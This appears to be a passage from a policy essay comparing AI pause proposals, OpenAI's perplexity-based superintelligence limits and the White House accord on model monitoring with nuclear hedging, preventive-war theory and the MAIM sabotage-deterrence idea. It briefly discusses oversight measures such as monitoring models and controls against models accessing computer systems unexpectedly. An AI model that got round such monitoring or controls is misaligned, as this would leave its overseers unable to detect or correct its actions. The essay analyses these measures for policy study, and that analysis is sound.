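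AI Futures Project welcomed the essay but does not think a slowdown by American companies would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. The group favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China the United States is serious, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This is a conditional plan between governments, and it has the same measurement problem. American officials would have to judge whether China was determined to race, and those who disliked the pause would have a reason to say it was.

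### OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far AI may surpass people, to preserve human control while companies continue to build more capable systems. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people's own abilities grow. At each threshold, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further.

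The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards the thresholds with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces.

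A company can calculate perplexity throughout training with little computation, so a test need not come too late. But different companies' figures are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving the whole of it a probability of one in 2^6,000 (own illustration). If one model divides the passage into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,500, their perplexities are 64 and 16. A shared trigger would therefore need rules on which text to use and how to count its pieces.

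Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without approaching the limit. OpenAI has published its own figures over time, but InfoCom points out that they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Common thresholds, like those in coordinated pausing, would reduce that disadvantage. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and called on other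 leading developers to promise the same.

So far, this is only a proposal for a conditional commitment. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. But they may have chosen a good time to propose them. If the companies do not yet know which of them would be first to reach the first threshold, each can still hope to gain from a rule that binds the leader.

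### The White House accord

The US government's main agreement with the companies uses dates instead of capability thresholds. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its text. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and give a board committee oversight of the whole system.

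These duties apply now, whatever a model can do. If the internal team or the auditor finds a problem, the company must fix it, but the accord does not require a pause. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord also does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits while meeting very different standards.

Officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce internal controls, including ones to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance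 by the same date. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

Outsiders can easily check some of these milestones, such as whether a company has hired an auditor. The quality of the controls is harder to check because the companies will write the minimum standards themselves. Each company also chooses and pays its auditor, who may hesitate to report a failure that would embarrass the client.

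No regulator can fine a company for breaking the accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "self-policing". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump considers it morally binding. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so falsely claiming to have completed an audit might have legal consequences, but openly missing a deadline probably would not.

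The accord says it may later make sense to turn its steps into law. Congress could then add the missing parts, such as a common test and a penalty larger than the gain from ignoring the test. The companies will find such a law easier to accept while each still expects to pass.

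## Stopping just short of a threshold, and the risk of preventive attack

A state that promises never to build a nuclear bomb can still assemble nearly everything it would need to build one. It might enrich uranium for power stations, knowing that the same machines could later enrich it for weapons. Ariel Levite called this strategy nuclear hedging in *Never Say Never Again* (2002), and placed it between pursuing a weapon and giving one up.

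A state can acquire a latent nuclear capability deliberately, as a hedge, or without planning to. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) uses "latency" only for the unplanned kind, which comes from civil or other military work and leaves a country more than two years from a bomb. A hedging state is more than six months away, and a "threshold state" could have a bomb within roughly three to six months of deciding to build it. These times are rough and don't show what a government intends. Japan, for example, could probably build a weapon within months, but there is little public evidence that it plans to.

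The main benefit of hedging is a short lead time. A government can postpone the decision to build a weapon without having to start from nothing if it later needs one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not forbid this, and a member can withdraw at ninety days' notice if its security is at stake. Hedging also helps in domestic politics, because a leader can tell supporters of a bomb that it is within reach and opponents that nobody is building it.

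A hedger can also ask for something in return for going no further. Levite and Dalton write that Sweden, while exploring nuclear weapons in the 1950s, obtained help with civil nuclear energy and a tacit promise of American protection. Italy drew American attention to its work on a bomb with France and Germany, and was eventually rewarded with a part in NATO's nuclear sharing. An enemy may also hesitate to attack a hedger, since an attack could persuade the hedger to finish the weapon.

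Other governments may not believe that the hedger intends to stop. It may have an innocent reason for enriching uranium. According to a commentary by RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, some countries are considering their own enrichment plants because Russia has over 40 percent of the world's capacity and supplies could be disrupted. But the Washington Institute lists five states that tried to produce weapons material secretly and were caught before they succeeded: Libya, Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran. Other governments therefore have reason to be suspicious, and may respond with sanctions or an attack.

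### Why a declining power may attack

War destroys things both sides value, so there is usually a peaceful bargain both would prefer. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why the two sides may fail to reach it even when each knows everything about the other. If one side will soon be much stronger, it cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength to demand more. The other side may attack while it still has the advantage.

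Suppose two states are dividing stakes worth 1 now and 10 later (own illustration). The declining side has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, but only a 30 percent chance once its rival has a new weapon. The winner takes everything, and war destroys 20 percent of the stakes. Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 11, or 6.16, to the declining side.

If the declining side waits, it can get at most 1 now, the full amount available. Later, its rival could expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10, or 5.6, from a war and will accept nothing less. That leaves 4.4 for the declining side, so waiting is worth at most 1 + 4.4, or 5.4, and it attacks.

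Both sides would do better than fighting today if the declining side got 7 and its rival 4, since the rival can expect only 2.64 from a war today. But the rival would have to accept 4 even after it has the weapon, when it could get 5.6 by fighting. It therefore has an incentive to promise this now and break the promise later.

| Share of the stakes that war destroys | Value of attacking now | Most that waiting can yield |
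|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.93 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 6.16 | 5.4 |
| 40% | 4.62 | 6.8 |

The declining side attacks if war would destroy less than about 25 percent of the stakes. A more destructive war makes waiting more attractive because it reduces both what an attack can win and what the stronger rival can later demand.

In general, Powell found that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the two sides would save by avoiding a war. If they care mainly about the long run, the declining side fights when

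Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys. If its chance falls by 40 percentage points, it fights unless war would destroy at least 29 percent of the stakes (own illustration).

A hedger may avoid a preventive attack by stopping early enough. In the example where war destroys 20 percent, the declining side prefers to wait as long as its later chance of winning stays above about 40 percent (own illustration). A rival that could prove it would stop at that point would be safe from attack. That is hard to prove, because the equipment and skills that make a latent capability useful also make it easy to go further.

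The speed of the change matters too. Powell reviews a model by James Fearon in which states bargain over territory that brings military power. If each concession changes the balance only a little, the weakening side keeps conceding and the two never fight. But a sudden shift in the balance, such as one caused by the loss of a mountain pass, can cause war. This is one reason a capability threshold can be more dangerous than steady progress towards the same level.

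The same reasoning applies to preemptive war. A state that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival. If two equally strong states would each win 65 percent of the time by attacking first, no peaceful division is safe when war destroys less than about 23 percent of the stakes (own illustration).

Powell also describes a reason to attack that does not depend on a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year. If a state must spend $2 billion a year indefinitely and the interest rate is 5 percent, the present value of that spending is $40 billion. A war expected to cost $30 billion and remove the threat for good would be cheaper (own illustration, including all figures). Leaders who reason this way need to be sure that the war would remove the threat.

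### Suspicion and inspection

In Powell's example, the declining side knows that its rival will get the weapon, but real governments often have to guess. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, found that peace prevails when a state's military investments are perfectly visible, because the state knows that starting a weapons programme would bring an attack. If the programme might go unnoticed, the state may be tempted to build the weapon before its rivals can stop it. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

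Suppose that a peaceful bargain would be worth 8 to the declining side if its rival is not building a weapon (own illustration). If war would destroy 20 percent of the stakes and the other numbers are unchanged, the declining side attacks when it thinks its rival is more than about 71 percent likely to be building one. If war would destroy only 10 percent, a likelihood of 32 percent is enough. A state that expects war to destroy less is therefore more likely to attack a rival that has no weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

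Inspections can prevent some of these mistakes. Suppose the declining side is 80 percent sure that its rival is building a weapon, and inspectors never raise a false alarm. If inspectors would detect a real programme 80 percent of the time and they find nothing, the declining side's suspicion should fall to 44 percent, so it waits. If they would detect one only 20 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers its suspicion only to 76 percent, and it still attacks (own illustration). Weak inspections may therefore fail to protect even an innocent state.

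The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material and checks whether states have declared all of it. But Levite and Dalton note that no international body has a formal mandate to check the other parts of a weapons programme, such as warhead design and missiles. A government's own experts can also be wrong about how close they are to a weapon. Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically possible, so a spy who read their reports might have been misled too.

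Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, modelled a state that gets imperfect information over several years about a rival's progress towards a nuclear weapon. Without an agreement to stop the rival's programme, the state waits until a weapon seems imminent, then attacks. Sometimes it waits too long and the rival surprises it with a finished weapon. At other times it attacks because it wrongly believes the weapon is almost ready.

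According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe warn that a policy meant to discourage some states from seeking weapons may encourage others. Better intelligence, for example, can have this effect, because a state that trusts its intelligence can wait longer before attacking, which makes it safer for a rival to start a programme and stop partway.

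How close a hedger can safely get to the threshold also depends on how quickly others can respond. Suppose a rival would need one month to notice that a hedger had decided to build a bomb, and another to prepare an attack (own illustration). If the hedger needs three months to finish the bomb, the rival can wait until it sees evidence of that decision. If the hedger needs only three weeks, the rival would respond too late. The rival must therefore decide whether to attack while the hedger is still holding back, so the shorter lead time makes the hedger less safe.

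### What latent capability has brought its holders

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, listed every plant they could find that could enrich uranium or separate plutonium between 1939 and 2012. They counted 241 plants in 31 countries, and only 10 of those countries went on to acquire nuclear weapons. Countries therefore often stop at latent capability, although 21 of the 31 built at least one plant in secret.

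They then compared these records with military disputes between 1945 and 2000. A state with at least one working plant and no nuclear weapons was nearly 40 percent less likely to be the target of a dispute in a given year, with the other variables in their model at their averages. The result held when they accounted for whether the state was trying to build a bomb. They also found at first that latent states started more disputes, but this finding was not robust once they accounted for active weapons programmes.

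Fuhrmann and Tkach call these findings preliminary and do not claim that latency caused the difference. Their measure treats a small laboratory the same as an industrial plant. Countries such as Japan and the Netherlands may also have been safer for reasons the model did not capture. Most disputes are far less serious than the bombing of a nuclear site, so a latent state might face fewer disputes overall and still run a higher risk of such an attack.

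In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark were more sceptical about how much protection latency offers. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Matthew Fuhrmann concluded that latency can deter rivals and increase a state's influence, but can also provoke conflict and arms races. The research therefore does not support a general rule that hedging makes a state safer or less safe.

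States have carried out more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes, according to the introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Many of the targets were officially peaceful and under IAEA inspection. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined cases from 1941 to 2000, including attacks that states seriously considered but did not carry out. Attacks were more likely if the two states had fought before, if their foreign policies conflicted, or if the state with the programme was highly autocratic. These findings help explain why nobody has bombed Japan's plants, although Japan is closer to a weapon than many states that have been attacked.

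### Osirak and Iran

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started running. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Conditions for a preventive strike were about as favourable as a planner could hope for, because the plutonium route depended on a single exposed target that Iraq could not quickly replace.

Even so, the raid may have made the longer-term danger worse. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no determined weapons programme before the attack and started a secret one in response. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed did more to stop the programme than the raid had.

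Iran was much closer to a weapon when Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of its atomic energy organisation, had said on television the year before that Iran had passed every scientific threshold, and compared this to having made the separate parts of a car. Levite and Dalton report that Iran had enough nearly weapons-grade uranium for several bombs and no plausible civilian use for it. No other state without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to 60 percent. Iranian officials maintained that all this was legal.

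If Iran meant these advances to discourage an attack, they failed. The bombing in 2025 did not end the conflict, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in 2026. *Israeli Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, describes Iran's setbacks in that war as substantial. But damage to buildings and machines is easier to observe than the loss of material or expertise, and Iran had more of both than Iraq had in 1981.

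As of July 2026, Levite and Dalton listed Iran among the states so far prevented from getting a bomb. They think Iran and others may now conclude that stopping at the threshold does not protect them and that they need a weapon. They also think some states may decide that even approaching the threshold is too risky. Poland's president has called for a security strategy based on "nuclear potential", and many South Korean politicians openly want a latent capability. Both countries are American allies, so they have less reason than Iran to fear an American attack and more reason to fear losing American protection.

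### Threatening to disable AI projects

States might also attack an AI project to stop a rival from becoming too powerful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such attacks could deter any state from trying to dominate the others with superintelligence. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

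Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it, and that states can discover and disable a rival's project fairly easily. The possible responses escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres and wider conflict. A government that expects rivals to disable its project should not start it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and they deny advocating attacks.

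Powell's theory gives some reason to think a state would carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that if AI systems took over AI research and made it ten times faster, a decade of progress would take one year. That is the kind of large, rapid shift that makes waiting dangerous. Sabotage would also destroy far less than a war, as long as it did not start one.

But the threat may not deter a state that expects to gain enough from the project. Suppose a project costs $200 billion and would be worth $500 billion to the state that completes it (own illustration). The state will not start if it thinks the chance of losing the project to sabotage is above 60 percent. If success would be worth $5 trillion, that chance would have to be above 96 percent to deter it. The saboteur would also have to keep succeeding, because a state that still has its engineers and money can try again.

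Critics, including Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), have questioned whether states could see enough to make MAIM work. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A small team might also find a better method that needs fewer chips. A state's threat is useless against a project it fails to detect, and the state may attack needlessly if it mistakes a harmless project for a dangerous one, as Debs and Monteiro's theory predicts.

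Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections, since a state that can show its data centres are harmless is less likely to have them attacked. They suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that AI systems could one day inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether the rival was keeping to the rules. Inspections could also help rivals that want to slow down together, but their purpose here would be to show a potential attacker which projects to leave alone.

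It is also unclear what would count as a bid for dominance. A nuclear test is a visible event, whereas AI systems improve a little with each new model. A state might tolerate each small improvement because none was worth a conflict, much as the weakening side in Fearon's model keeps making concessions. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on which responses are more serious and to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary services. That would make an attack easier to interpret, but governments would still have to agree on what justified one. A ban on fully automated AI research might be clearer than a ban on seeking dominance, although companies already use AI for much of their research and could dispute when it had become fully automated.

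Perhaps the most serious objection to MAIM is that it risks escalation. It requires a state to strike before its rival has attacked anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens a response after an attack. A rival with nuclear weapons could threaten to retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but warns that better surveillance and security could eventually make covert sabotage impossible. States could then enforce the threat only with missiles, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

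To reduce this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities and improving ways to disable projects without physical force. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A government that expected to gain a decisive advantage might still pay this. An agreement to remain vulnerable would also need monitoring, and a state that saw its rival start digging might attack before the work was finished.

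In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics by arguing that the alternatives are worse. The original MAIM proposal rejects a voluntary pause because armed forces want the same dangerous abilities that would trigger the pause, and because nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. This is a fair criticism of a pause without inspections, but MAIM also depends on knowing what a rival is doing, and a mistake could start a war.

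The danger may begin well before either side has superintelligence. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, studied military technologies that neither side yet has. They found that war is more likely when one side is expected to get the technology first, and when both sides expect to fight once it does. A government that announces a national project to win the AI race gives its rivals reason to think it will get there first. A rival that threatens to disable the project encourages both sides to expect a fight once the project succeeds.

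Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last decades. They hope states will use the time to adopt better verification that would let them develop more capable AI without provoking an attack. Sabotage could provide some of that time, but a state whose project has just been disabled may be less willing to let the saboteur's inspectors into its next one.
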